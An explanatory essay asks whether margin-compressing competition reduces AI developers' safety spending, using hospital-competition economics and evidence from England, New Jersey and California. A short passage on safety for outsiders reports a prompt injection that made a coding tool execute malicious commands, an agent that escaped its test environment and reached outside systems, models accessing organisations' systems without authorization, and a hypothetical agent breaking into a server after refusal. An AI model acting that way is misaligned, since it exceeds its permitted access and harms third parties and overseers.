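# Does margin-compressing competition erode safety investment at AI developers?

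## The claim, its premises and the comparison with hospitals

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level available. They sell access to their models, largely to the same customers, and spend part of their funds on making harm from those models less likely. A common worry in AI policy is that competition reduces this spending.

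The strongest version of the claim is that price competition can lead even developers that are neither careless nor cynical to cut testing. When rivals force prices down, a developer earns less on every sale and must save somewhere. Customers quickly notice when a model becomes slower or less capable, but they cannot tell whether its developer tested it for six months or six weeks. Testing is therefore easy to cut, and a developer that refuses to cut it has higher costs than its rivals without offering customers any benefit they can see.

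Published versions of the claim are more guarded and tend to mix competition on price with competition on speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, warns that companies investing heavily in reducing risk, for instance by delaying a release for more testing, may lose ground to companies that put speed first. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that developers have some profit motive for safety if the market or fear of regulation demands it, but that fierce competition may distort the calculation. Racing means spending on speed to reach a capability or a market before rivals do. It differs from price competition because it can crowd out safety even at a developer with wide margins, as in the model described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

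### The argument in four premises

Set out step by step, the argument about price runs like this:

1. Price competition weakens the reward for quality that buyers cannot see.
2. Thin margins drain the money that pays for safety.
3. Competition is compressing frontier developers' margins.
4. Neither buyers nor the law holds safety up.

Conclusion: safety investment falls.

Premises 1 and 2 describe separate channels, either of which is enough for the conclusion. In the incentive channel (premise 1), each customer won by better quality brings in less profit, so the firm spends less on quality even if it has plenty of cash. In the budget channel (premise 2), the firm still wants to spend on quality but is short of money, so it cuts what it can postpone. Showing that developers can always raise more money from investors would therefore rebut only the budget channel.

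Premise 3 is a factual claim about one industry, but other industries offer precedents. *Up the Stack* surveys railroads, electricity, telecoms and airlines and finds that the firms that built the capacity mostly ended up with thin margins because of competition, regulation or commoditization (products becoming so alike that buyers choose mainly on price). It also argues that AI companies may avoid this if they can make themselves as hard to leave as sellers of business software, so the precedents do not settle whether the premise is true.

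Premise 4 rules out three ways safety could survive a price war: customers could refuse to buy unsafe models, the state could impose a safety floor (a minimum level of safety that every developer must meet), or courts could make developers pay for the harm they cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons to doubt that courts would do this: victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the company that built the application, the company that deployed it and the user. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) builds this into its economic model, in which a developer whose technology causes a catastrophe bears only part of the damage.

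In the conclusion, "falls" means that a developer spends less on safety than it would have at wider margins. A fast-growing company can raise its safety budget every year and still spend less than it would have without the price war, so a rising budget does not by itself refute the claim.

### Margin, elasticity and safety investment

Margin is price minus cost as a share of price, and its size depends on which costs are included. Suppose a developer sells $100 million of access to its models a year, and spends $40 million running them for customers and another $50 million on research and staff. Its gross margin, which counts only the cost of serving customers, is 60%. Its operating margin, which also counts research and staff, is 10%. If a rival forces the developer to cut its prices by a fifth and it sells the same amount, revenue drops to $80 million, the gross margin to 50% and the operating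 margin to minus 12.5%.

The two figures matter for different premises. Gross margin matters for the incentive channel. A customer who used to bring in $60 over the cost of service now brings in $40, so winning that customer through better quality is worth a third less. The budget channel starts with the company's overall result, which has gone from a $10 million profit to a $10 million loss.

How strongly a firm responds depends on its customers' price elasticity and quality elasticity. Price elasticity is the percentage of sales a firm loses when it raises its price by one percent, and commoditization increases it. Quality elasticity is the percentage of sales a firm gains when it raises quality by one percent, and it is low when buyers cannot see quality. *What Do We Know About Competition and Quality in Health Care Markets?* (Gaynor, 2006) shows that, in a standard model, the share of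 revenue a firm spends on quality depends on the ratio between the two elasticities. Premise 1 says, in effect, that competition raises the price elasticity of AI models much more than it raises the quality elasticity of their safety.

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer spends to make harm from its models less likely. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, counts collecting or generating extra training data and doing additional alignment training, which teaches a model to avoid toxic language or advice it is not qualified to give, for example. Safety investment also includes red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and delaying a release to finish tests. These are all inputs, so a developer that finds a more efficient way to train a well-behaved model may invest less without being less safe.

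### Safety for buyers and safety for outsiders

Much of the disagreement about the claim arises because people use "safety" to mean both safety for buyers, which protects paying customers, and safety for outsiders, which protects everyone else.

A coding assistant that outsiders can turn against its user is unsafe for its buyers. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, concerns planted instructions that led Anthropic's coding tool to execute malicious commands, exposing the developers using it. Tsoy gives a milder case, in which a travel agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice to a traveller who asks about the terms for cancelling a booking. Because the agency pays for the model and its own reputation suffers, it has a reason to pay more for a safer one.

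The incentives are different when AI harms people who aren't the developer's customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations in which people tried to use its Claude models for cyberattacks, scams and biological misuse. The victims of a scam bought nothing from the developer, and the scammer, who did, would prefer a model with fewer safeguards. The same applies to sexual images of real people made without their consent, an example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The most serious case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human interests, nobody can stop it, and the victims could include almost everyone.

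Some failures harm a third party but can also come to matter to the customer. For example, a company might ask a coding agent to assemble a dataset, and the agent might break into a third party's server after being refused access. The server's owner bears the damage, while the customer gets the dataset it ordered. The customer has a strong interest in better-behaved agents if the owner traces the intrusion and sues, but none if nobody traces it. How far such a case counts as safety for buyers therefore depends on liability and detection. Comparable behaviour has already occurred in tests, though not in work for customers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent kept pursuing its assigned task after escaping its test environment and reaching outside systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models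 had accessed three organisations' systems without authorization.

The distinction matters because premise 4 can be false for one kind of safety and true for the other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes roughly this position, arguing that fierce competition will lead to considerable safety spending for many types of accident, but that frontier developers neglect research into catastrophic risks.

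### Why hospitals are the comparison

Direct evidence on AI is scarce. Choi and colleagues note that competition authorities in Portugal, France, Britain and Japan have published reports on the market for large AI models, but that none of these reports systematically examined how competition affects safety. Health economists have studied a closely related question for three decades.

Hospitals are a useful comparison because poor quality can kill and patients struggle to judge quality. Governments have also changed the rules of competition while researchers counted deaths. England is the clearest case, and Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper trace its history in *Death by Market Power* (2010). From 1991 public hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities, which negotiated over price and quality with very little information about quality. In 1997 a new government kept the contracts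 but replaced competition with long-term cooperation. In 2006 patients gained a choice of five hospitals, and the state began to set the price of almost all treatment.

These changes moved English hospitals between two pricing regimes. In a free-price regime, hospitals set or negotiate their own prices. England had this regime in the early 1990s, and the private part of American health care has it now. Insurers there bargain with hospitals and can drop those that charge too much. In a fixed-price regime, the state sets the price of each treatment, so hospitals compete only on quality. Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, uses this regime, and England also used it after 2006. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) explains that English hospitals then received a national tariff for each treatment, but only if they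 attracted the patient. Many American hospitals operate under both regimes at once, which complicates the American evidence.

AI developers set their own prices, so hospitals that do the same are the closer comparison. Hospitals with fixed prices are still useful to study because they show what competition does when it can't change prices. When a government lowers the fixed price it pays hospitals, it also reduces their margins without a price war, so researchers can study the effect of thin margins separately from that of price competition.

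### Measuring quality and competition

The most common measure of hospital quality in this research is the share of heart-attack patients who die, usually within about 30 days of admission. In England that share averaged 13.8% between 2002 and 2008, according to Cooper and colleagues, so deaths are frequent enough to compare hospitals. Doctors can identify a heart attack easily, prompt treatment makes a clear difference, and a hospital can hardly disguise a death. Gaynor and colleagues note that English ambulances take these patients to the nearest hospital, so hospitals have little room to improve their figures by admitting healthier people.

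But if the ambulance chooses the hospital, hospitals are not competing for heart-attack patients, so it is unclear why competition would affect their care. The usual answer is that competition for other patients improves or damages the whole hospital, and that the effect appears first in the most fragile patients, whom Gaynor calls the "canary in the mine shaft". Mordoh (2011), in *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures*, is less convinced because nobody has shown in detail how the effect spreads from one department to another. He cites American data in which hospitals' death rates for different conditions correlate only weakly, at 0.30 to 0.34, so a hospital that treats heart attacks well may treat strokes badly.

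To measure competition, most studies use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which adds up the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. Take three hospitals with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the patients:

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration, so a lower score means more competition. A monopoly scores 10,000, and three firms with equal shares score 3,333. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* sets the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800, and most hospital markets exceed it. *Competition in Health Care Markets* (Gaynor and Town, 2012) gives an average hospital-market score of 3,261 for American metropolitan areas with under three million people in 2006. In this literature, a "competitive" market is often one with a handful of rivals, about as many as there are at the frontier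 of AI.

The HHI can mislead because a very good hospital draws patients away from its neighbours and so makes its own market look concentrated. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that concentration produces quality. Gaynor and colleagues avoid this by predicting where patients would go, largely from how far they live from each hospital, and computing the index from those predictions. A more important limitation for AI is that the HHI measures the number and size of sellers, whereas the claim about AI concerns margins. A few large sellers can still fight a ruinous price war.

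### Where the comparison is weakest

Most American hospitals are non-profit and English ones are largely public, so their managers may care about quality for reasons that a company's shareholders do not share. A larger difference is that a bad hospital harms its own customers, whereas an AI model can also harm people who never bought it, such as someone whose bank account a criminal empties with the model's help. Hospital research is therefore evidence only about safety for buyers, and specifically for buyers who have trouble judging quality.

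For this reason, evidence that competition harms hospital patients would carry over to AI more easily than evidence that it helps them. If competition harms patients, who can sometimes go to another hospital, then people who aren't an AI developer's customers and can't take their business elsewhere have at least as much to fear, unless the law protects them better. If competition helps patients, it is probably because hospitals earn money by attracting them, an incentive that developers don't have with the victims of a cyberattack.

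## How a lower price changes the reward for quality

The ratio of quality elasticity to price elasticity comes from Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner's 1954 model of advertising budgets, which Gaynor adapts to quality. The model puts premise 1 in numerical terms and shows when the premise fails.

### The Dorfman-Steiner condition

Suppose a firm sells q units at price p. Each unit costs c to supply, plus dz for quality, where z is the level of quality and d is what each step of quality costs. The firm also has fixed costs F, which stay the same however much it sells. Sales depend on price and quality, so:

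profit = q(p, z) × (p − c − dz) − F

The term in brackets, m, is the amount the firm keeps on each unit. The firm chooses price and quality together, and at the most profitable combination a small change in either leaves profit unchanged.

If the firm raises its price by 1%, it collects an extra 1% of p on every unit. It also loses some sales, a percentage equal to the price elasticity, and each lost sale costs it m. Gain and loss balance when:

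p = price elasticity × m

If the firm raises quality by 1%, it pays an extra 1% of dz on every unit. It gains sales, a percentage equal to the quality elasticity, and each is worth m. These balance when:

dz = quality elasticity × m

Dividing the second line by the first gives the Dorfman-Steiner condition:

dz / p = quality elasticity / price elasticity

If price competition doubles the price elasticity of demand and nothing else changes, spending on quality as a share of revenue halves.

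For an example, let the other unit costs be 60 and combine the two balance conditions to find the price.

| Price elasticity | Quality elasticity | Price | Quality spending per unit | Share of price | Kept per unit (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 150 | 15 | 10% | 75 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 85.71 | 4.29 | 5% | 21.43 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 92.31 | 9.23 | 10% | 23.08 |

In the first row, 1% more quality costs 0.15 per unit. It raises sales by 0.2%, and each sale earns 75, so the gain is also 0.15 per unit. If a new rival raises the price elasticity to 4 and the firm keeps spending 15 per unit on quality, its best price is 100 and it keeps only 25 per unit. Another 1% of quality still costs 0.15 but brings in only 0.05, so the firm cuts quality spending until the cost and the gain are equal again, at 4.29 per unit. This is 71% less than before, because the firm now spends half as large a share of a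 much lower price on quality.

In the third row, competition also makes customers twice as responsive to quality. The share returns to 10%, but spending per unit recovers only to 9.23. The quality elasticity would have to triple, to 0.6, to bring spending per unit back to 15.

Whether a cut in quality does harm depends on how much quality the firm was providing before. Gaynor points out that a firm with market power may start out spending more on quality than it is worth to customers, in which case a cut could be an improvement. But wide margins don't guarantee good quality. A monopolist chooses quality to suit the customer who is barely willing to buy, and ignores how much its loyal customers would value something better. In one of Gaynor's examples, the monopolist supplies exactly half the best level of quality.

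### When quality is a fixed cost

The calculation so far treats quality as a cost added to every unit. Some AI safety spending works this way, such as spending on software that screens each request, but most of it is a fixed cost. Testing a model before release, for example, costs the same whether a thousand or a hundred million people use it.

Let total spending on quality be kz, so that quality is proportional to spending:

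profit = q(p, z) × (p − c) − kz

Raising quality by 1% now costs 1% of kz in total, and the extra sales bring in p − c each. The balance is:

kz = quality elasticity × (p − c) × q

The rule for price has not changed, so (p − c) / p still equals 1 / price elasticity. Dividing both sides by revenue, pq, gives:

kz / pq = quality elasticity / price elasticity

The ratio is the same as before. The share is smaller if quality rises more slowly than spending. For example, the share is half as large when 1% more spending raises quality by only 0.5%.

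A developer's total safety spending can rise even when a price war reduces the share of revenue it spends on safety. Suppose a developer with revenue of $100 million spends 10% of it, or $10 million, on safety. If a price war halves that share to 5% while revenue triples to $300 million, the developer spends $15 million, 50% more than before. It can also extend the resulting safety improvements to any number of customers at no extra cost.

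Whether this rebuts the claim depends on why revenue grew. If it tripled because the models became more useful, a developer with its old margins would have spent $30 million on safety (10% of $300 million), so the price war cut safety spending by $15 million. The growth counts against the claim only if low prices caused it, and that requires a very large rise in sales. When prices fall by half, sales must rise sixfold for revenue to triple. One developer might achieve this by taking customers from its rivals, but if all of them cut prices together, the new sales must come from people and uses for which the old price was too high.

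More rivals can also reduce each developer's safety spending even if prices don't change. If ten developers split the revenue that two used to share, each has a fifth as much and, if it spends the same share of revenue on safety, a fifth of the safety budget. But a thorough test of a model costs each developer as much as before.

### When the state sets the price

When the price is fixed, competition can no longer reduce the profit on each customer. Suppose the state pays a hospital 100 for a treatment that costs 60, so each extra patient brings in a profit of 40. If better nursing would attract ten more patients, the hospital should be willing to pay up to 400 for it. If a second hospital then opens nearby, patients can compare the two, and the same improvement might attract twenty patients and be worth 800.

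In Gaynor's model, quality rises with the number of hospitals and with the margin, as long as the price exceeds the cost of treating one more patient. If the state lowers its price from 100 to 80, the hospital's total margin on the twenty patients falls back to 400, which removes the extra reward from competition. At a price of 55, the hospital loses 5 on every patient it attracts.

Whether prices are fixed or set by firms, the reward for quality is the number of customers it attracts multiplied by the profit from each one. Competition tends to increase the number of customers that better quality attracts. When firms set their own prices, competition also lowers the profit from each customer, so theory gives a clear answer about competition's effect on quality only when prices are fixed.

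Even when prices are fixed, the prediction that competition raises quality depends on assumptions, which *Hospital quality competition under fixed prices* (Gravelle, Santos and colleagues, 2012) sets out. More hospitals must make patients more responsive to quality, hospitals must maximise profit and accept everyone who comes, and an additional patient must always cost the same to treat. Margins must also be positive, which is not certain everywhere. Norway, for example, pays hospitals only about 40 to 60% of average cost per treatment. If hospitals lose money on each patient, more competition can lower quality, because each hospital has a financial reason to be worse than its neighbours and only regulators and the threat of malpractice suits restrain it.

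A single price can also cover patients whose treatment costs differ widely. Gravelle and colleagues cite a model in which competing hospitals improve care for patients who are cheap to treat and skimp on care for expensive ones, so average quality could hide a decline for the people who most need care.

### When buyers see prices better than quality

Dranove and Satterthwaite (1992), in *Monopolistic Competition when Price and Quality are not Perfectly Observable*, study a market in which buyers observe price and quality imprecisely. They find that giving buyers better information about prices can leave society worse off, because price competition may become so intense relative to quality competition that firms choose quality far below the best level. In terms of the Dorfman-Steiner condition, the better information raises the price elasticity without raising the quality elasticity.

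Publishing better information about quality should usually give hospitals more reason to improve, but Gravelle and colleagues describe an exception when one hospital is much better than the other. When information is poor, some patients misjudge the gap and are nearly undecided, so either hospital could attract them with a small improvement. With accurate information, almost all patients clearly prefer the better hospital. A small improvement would then sway few of them, so both hospitals have less reason to improve.

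### The price of a good reputation

Buyers who can't judge quality in advance may still find out later and take their business elsewhere. This gives firms a reason to keep their promises, but only if future business is profitable.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) assumes that customers tell each other about every broken promise at once and never trust the firm again. Even under this assumption, which favours buyers, a firm cheats whenever competition has pushed the price of high quality down to its cost, because it makes no profit on future sales and so loses nothing by forfeiting them. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality they can check for themselves, so nobody supplies anything better.

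High quality therefore needs a price above cost. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculates how far above, with r as the interest rate over the time between purchases:

price = cost of high quality + r × (cost of high quality − cost of minimum quality)

Suppose high quality costs 100, minimum quality costs 60, customers buy once a year and the interest rate is 10%. At a price of 104, an honest firm earns 4 a year, starting now and continuing indefinitely, which is worth 44 today. A firm that cheats by selling minimum quality at that price earns 44 once. The price must therefore be at least 104, because at any lower price cheating is more profitable than honesty.

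The premium has to be much larger when customers are slow to discover a product's true quality. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of quality that buyers struggle to detect even after purchase. In his model, if customers have only a one-in-ten chance each year of noticing the true quality, the premium rises tenfold, from 4 to 40, and the price must be 140. A price war that cut the price to 120 would still give firms good reason to maintain quality that customers notice within a year, but no good reason to maintain the hidden safety feature. This is probably the best theoretical argument for expecting thin margins to damage safety before anything else.

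Shapiro's formula also shows how a safety floor could help. If high quality costs 100 to produce and the law raises the cost of the cheapest permitted product from 60 to 80, a firm that cheats saves 20 instead of 40. The premium needed to keep firms honest also falls by half, so firms can maintain high quality at lower prices.

The premium may not last. If every firm earns more than its costs, each has a reason to undercut the others to win more customers. Shapiro avoids this problem by assuming that buyers distrust any new firm charging less than the full premium. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, asks whether sensible buyers would be so suspicious. Once a customer has paid, cheating saves the firm the same 40 whether the price was 104 or 101. The firm stays honest because of what it expects to earn later, and a firm whose discount has won lasting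 customers expects to earn more. Buyers can therefore trust the discounted offer. But since every firm can make the same offer, competition removes the premium that kept them all honest, and they stop producing high quality.

Kranton's result holds only if the discount wins enough customers who stay and doesn't make the firm's market share more erratic. Erratic market share matters because a firm with unusually many customers this year is tempted to exploit them while it can. If customers leave as soon as the discount ends, undercutting isn't worthwhile and the premium is more likely to last. Customer loyalty therefore makes a reputation valuable but also gives firms a reason to start a price war.

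The result also assumes that firms don't punish each other for cutting prices. Kranton suggests this helps explain why medieval guilds limited entry, working hours and the number of apprentices as well as inspecting their members' goods. Inspection alone would have exposed cheats but not preserved the profits that made honesty worthwhile.

Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* is more favourable to competition. In its model, buyers see only a noisy signal of a firm's effort, and competition lets disappointed buyers switch to another firm. The threat of losing them makes good firms work harder. The two models are compatible if competition helps quality by giving customers an alternative and harms it by eroding the price premium. Both effects require customers to notice bad quality eventually, which they may never do for some kinds of AI safety.

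### When firms choose quality before price

A developer tests an AI model before release and can change its price at any time afterwards. *Quality competition, welfare, and regulation* (Ma and Burgess, 1993) and *Price Regulation and Quality of Service* (Kamien and Vincent) present similar economic models of competition between two firms in which this order matters.

When one of two equal firms improves its product, its disadvantaged rival responds in the quickest way it can, by cutting its price. The first firm then has to lower its own price or lose some of the customers it had hoped to win, so it recovers less of what it spent. Both firms expect this and hold back on quality to avoid a price war. Quality ends up below the best level even if customers can judge it perfectly.

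As Gaynor explains, the result in Ma and Burgess's model depends on quality being a fixed cost and on firms choosing quality before price. If firms choose both at the same time, quality is at its best level. AI development looks more like the unfavourable case, since much of the safety work is a fixed cost and comes before pricing. Regulating the price can remove the problem in these models, but Kamien and Vincent find that quality may be too high or too low unless the regulated price is exactly right.

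### Firms that care about more than profit

Many people who run hospitals want patients to get better, and some people at AI companies want their models to be safe whether or not safety increases sales. Gaynor models a non-profit hospital that values quality for its own sake, and finds that it behaves like a profit-seeking hospital with a lower cost of providing quality. It provides more quality at any given price, but it responds to rivals and to the price in the same direction as a profit-seeking hospital, so a lower price can still reduce quality even when the people in charge care about it.

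*Hospital Competition and Quality with Regulated Prices* (Brekke, Siciliani and Straume, 2009) allows for more complicated costs and finds that the effect of competition becomes ambiguous. Gravelle and colleagues explain why, drawing on later work by the same three economists. A hospital that cares about patients will treat some of them at a loss. If competition makes patients more responsive to quality, any improvement attracts more of these loss-making patients, and the added expense discourages the hospital from improving. But the hospital also values helping each additional patient, which encourages improvement, and either effect can be larger.

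The second effect is weaker for AI because outsiders are not a developer's customers, so its concern for them gives it no extra reason to compete for sales through safety.

### Effort that moves to what people measure

In the models above, quality is a single thing, but in practice a firm has to maintain several kinds of quality, which compete for the same staff and equipment. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in a 1991 theory of how employers should reward people who have more than one task. If a school pays its teachers for test scores, they will spend more time preparing students for the tests and less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure. A stronger reward for the measured task draws more effort away from the other. The damage is smaller, or absent, where doing one task well also helps with the other.

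For an AI developer, the measured tasks include speed, price and scores on published tests of ability. If competition makes customers respond more to these while their response to safety stays the same, the developer gains more from training a more capable model and may move computing time there from safety testing. This can happen even when margins are wide and the total budget for quality is rising. The same effect weakens the optimistic result for fixed prices, because hospitals that compete harder on what patients can see may neglect other parts of care.

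The argument is weaker for safety work that also makes a product better. Training a model to follow instructions reliably prevents some accidents and pleases customers, but searching for dangerous behaviour that almost no customer will encounter doesn't have that second benefit.

### What each channel predicts

All of these models describe the incentive channel and exclude the budget channel. The fixed costs F in the profit function at the start of this section appear in neither of the two balance conditions, so a firm that loses $10 million a year after fixed costs chooses the same quality as one that makes $10 million, as long as it stays in business and can borrow for any spending that will pay off. The budget channel operates when a firm has trouble borrowing, for instance because investors can't tell a useful safety programme from a wasteful one.

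If lower margins weaken the incentive to invest in safety, rich and poor developers alike will cut that investment. They will mostly cut safety measures that buyers can't see. New money from investors won't reverse the cuts, but giving buyers a reliable way to compare safety might.

Under the budget channel, the developers with the weakest finances should cut first, while a division of a rich company may escape cuts. The cuts will fall on whatever spending can be postponed, whether or not buyers can see it, and new funding should reverse them. A loss unrelated to prices, such as a failed investment, should have the same effect. Such losses are useful to researchers because they reduce a firm's cash without changing what a customer is worth to it.

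The difference is greatest with safety for outsiders. If customers don't care about it, its quality elasticity is zero, and dividing zero by any price elasticity still gives zero. A purely profit-seeking developer would spend nothing on it to please customers even with very wide margins, so thinner margins can't reduce the reward further. A developer that does spend on it must have another motive, such as conviction, the law or fear of a scandal. The incentive channel would matter again if a scandal drove customers away. Otherwise, a price war threatens safety for outsiders mainly through the budget channel, by leaving less money for work that doesn't pay for itself.

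## Hospitals that compete on price

In theory, competition can raise or lower quality when hospitals set their own prices, and the evidence from England, the United States and the Netherlands is mixed. England in the 1990s fits premise 1 best.

### How England's internal market worked

Under the 1991 reform, hospitals became independent public bodies called trusts and competed for annual contracts. Local health authorities bought care for most people in their area, but family doctors could choose to become "fundholders" and receive a budget to buy some hospital care for their own patients.

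*Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000) explains why price mattered to both kinds of buyer. Health authorities had tight budgets. Fundholders could keep what they saved if they invested it in their practices, which also gave them more to retire on. Patients paid nothing and cared about quality, but they had little choice of family doctor and so could not easily leave a buyer who ignored their wishes. Even conscientious buyers had little information about quality, because the government did not publish hospitals' death rates until 1999.

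The rules required hospitals to charge their average cost and barred them from carrying a surplus into the next year. Regulators could easily check this for a whole hospital, so hospitals probably complied overall, but they did not comply in individual specialties. Earlier work by Propper found somewhat lower prices where hospitals had more rivals. Hospitals therefore competed on price while the rules kept their overall margins very thin.

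### More rivals, more deaths, shorter waits

To measure competition, Propper and her co-authors used a digital road map to find the area within 30 minutes' drive of each hospital. They calculated the number of trusts per head of population in that area and, as an alternative, the share of its residents who could reach more than 20 trusts. Both measures are based on the hospitals patients could reach, whether or not they used them.

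The study covered 202 trusts from 1995 to 1998. On average, 19% of patients aged 50 or over who arrived as emergencies with a heart attack died in hospital within 30 days. After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, hospital size and type, and local unemployment, the study found that the death rate was about 0.9 percentage points higher at a hospital at the 75th percentile of competition than at one at the 25th. The average hospital admitted about 320 such patients a year, so this amounts to roughly three more deaths a year at such a hospital.

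However, comparing different places at one time can mislead. Hospitals cluster in inner cities, where people are poorer and sicker, and the adjustments may not fully account for this. Propper and colleagues also looked at heart-attack deaths in nearly 8,000 small districts, including deaths outside hospital. In most districts, the death rate rose with the number of hospitals within reach, but it fell in the roughly 1,500 districts with the most choice, where residents could reach at least 15 trusts.

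A later study, *Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008), addressed this problem by following hospitals through changes in government policy. The government introduced competition in 1991, promoted it until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. An earlier version of the study, *Competition and Quality* (2003), found that the gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when competition was at its height. If poverty alone explained the higher death rates in competitive areas, there would be no obvious reason for the gap to follow these changes in policy.

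This study also found a much larger effect than the earlier one. Over the whole period, the extra deaths associated with competition outnumbered the lives saved by better medical technology. The earlier estimate may be smaller partly because it covers 1995 to 1998, when the government was already retreating from competition.

Waiting times fell in competitive areas. Bevan and Skellern (2011), in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*, add that hospitals in these areas admitted more patients for planned treatment. Buyers could observe waiting times and prices but not the quality of emergency care. Propper, Burgess and Gossage conclude that hospitals cut the quality nobody was measuring to shorten waiting times.

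### Testing that interpretation

Since hospitals do not compete for heart-attack patients, care may have improved for the patients they did compete for, and the researchers accept that competition could have raised quality overall. A shorter wait for a hip replacement is an improvement. Heart-attack deaths are also a poor guide to the quality of hip operations. Using English data from 2009–10, Bevan and Skellern found no significant relationship between hospitals' overall death rates and the gains patients reported from hip replacements or hernia repairs.

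This objection weakens any claim that competition made English hospitals worse overall. It weakens premise 1 less, because that premise concerns only the quality that buyers cannot see.

However, it casts doubt on the mechanism. If buyers could not see the quality of heart-attack care, its quality elasticity was already close to zero, so a fall in the profit from each contract cannot explain much of the decline. More likely, managers moved staff and attention to waiting lists (the multitasking problem), or hospitals were short of money. The English evidence supports the prediction that price competition harms hidden quality, but it does not specifically support the incentive channel.

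Competition may also have been too weak to cause so many deaths. Bevan and Skellern point out that trusts could not keep their surpluses, so they had little to gain from winning more business. They cite an evaluation in which Le Grand and colleagues found little measurable change from the internal market and concluded that "the incentives were too weak and the constraints were too strong". Managers did have something to lose, though, because the government treated a deficit as a sign of bad management.

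Another possible explanation is that when an area has more hospitals, each treats fewer patients and gets less practice. American studies of heart bypass surgery suggest that practice affects outcomes. But when Propper, Burgess and Green adjusted for the number of heart-attack patients, total admissions or beds, their estimate hardly changed. Their measure misses patients who die after going home, but adjusting for length of stay also made little difference.

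Random variation is a further concern, particularly in small hospitals. If the true death rate is 19%, the typical chance error in a hospital's rate for one year is:

√(0.19 × 0.81 / number of patients)

For 320 patients this is 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the estimated effect of competition. For 55 patients, about the American average in one study that Propper and her co-authors cite, it is 5.3 points. In that study, 16.7% of the hospitals ranked in the best tenth were still there two years later, and 14.7% had fallen to the worst tenth. English rankings were more stable, with 21% of the best hospitals still in the best tenth after two years and only about 5% in the worst.

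Averaging over three years and 202 hospitals removes much of this noise. The remaining noise should affect hospitals in much the same way whether they have many rivals or few, so it makes a real effect harder to detect but does not tend to create a false one. Noise is therefore a better reason to doubt studies that find no effect in small hospitals than to doubt the English result.

### Price deregulation and patients who cannot pay

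New Jersey had set hospital prices for all insurers since 1978, but in 1992 it let hospitals and insurers negotiate them. *Market Reform in New Jersey and Quality of Care* (Volpp, Williams and Pauly, 2003) uses a sample of 286,640 heart-attack patients to compare how death rates changed between 1990–92 and 1994–96 in New Jersey and neighbouring New York, which kept its price controls until 1997.

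Among insured patients, deaths kept falling in New York and levelled off in New Jersey, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Among uninsured patients, the death rate in New York fell from 12% in 1992 to 8% in 1996, while in New Jersey it rose from 7.8% to 8.3%. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, deaths among New Jersey's uninsured rose by an estimated 41 to 57% relative to New York, or about 99 additional deaths.

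Treatment also changed after the reform. Before it, 36.4% of uninsured heart-attack patients in New Jersey had a cardiac catheterization, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart to examine it. Its use then grew more slowly than in New York, and the rate for these patients ended up 9 to 17 percentage points lower than if it had followed New York's trend. The rate for insured patients also fell behind, but by less.

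Volpp and colleagues offer an explanation close to the budget channel. Hospitals pay for the care of uninsured patients mainly out of what they earn on everyone else, so pressure on margins is likely to hurt uninsured patients first. These patients are the nearest hospital equivalent to the people whom safety for outsiders protects, because they depend on the quality of the service but bring in little or no revenue.

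New Jersey also cut its subsidies for treating uninsured patients, from $700 million in 1992 to $350 million in 1996, so hospitals would have had less money for these patients even if prices had stayed the same. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of price competition. Gaynor and Town also note that the study has no evidence on how far deregulation lowered prices.

Most of the relative increase comes from the sharp improvement in New York, and by 1996 uninsured patients in the two states died at almost the same rate, so New York might have been catching up. The researchers checked this against a national sample of 364,273 patients. The national trend resembled New York's, which makes it more likely that New Jersey was the exception. Still, the study is better evidence that hospitals short of money cut care for patients who cannot pay than that price competition harms paying patients.

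### Insurers that can drop a hospital

The evidence from California is less favourable to premise 1. Many privately insured Americans belong to health maintenance organizations (HMOs), insurers that send members to a limited network of hospitals. In *Competition, Payers, and Hospital Quality*, Gowrisankaran and Town (2002) studied hospitals in Los Angeles County, using heart-attack deaths from 1991 to 1993 and pneumonia deaths from 1989 to 1992. They predicted where patients would go, mainly from distance and hospital size. They then used the predictions to measure each hospital's market power separately for HMO patients and for Medicare patients, for whom the government sets prices.

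Hospitals with 10% more market power over HMO patients had a 3.4% higher heart-attack death rate, or about half a percentage point on an average rate of 14.9%. Their pneumonia death rate was an estimated 1.0% higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. So stronger competition for patients whose insurers bargain over price went with fewer heart-attack deaths, the opposite of the English result. Other research on the same area found that hospitals charged HMOs less when the HMOs could easily switch to other hospitals, so hospitals there did compete on price.

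The relationship was reversed for Medicare patients. Hospitals with 10% more market power had 3.5% fewer heart-attack deaths and 3.4% fewer pneumonia deaths. Gowrisankaran and Town suggest that Medicare may have paid too little, in which case competition can lower quality even when prices are fixed. Gaynor and Town find this plausible for pneumonia but doubtful for heart attacks, because treating heart disease was profitable enough to attract new specialist hospitals.

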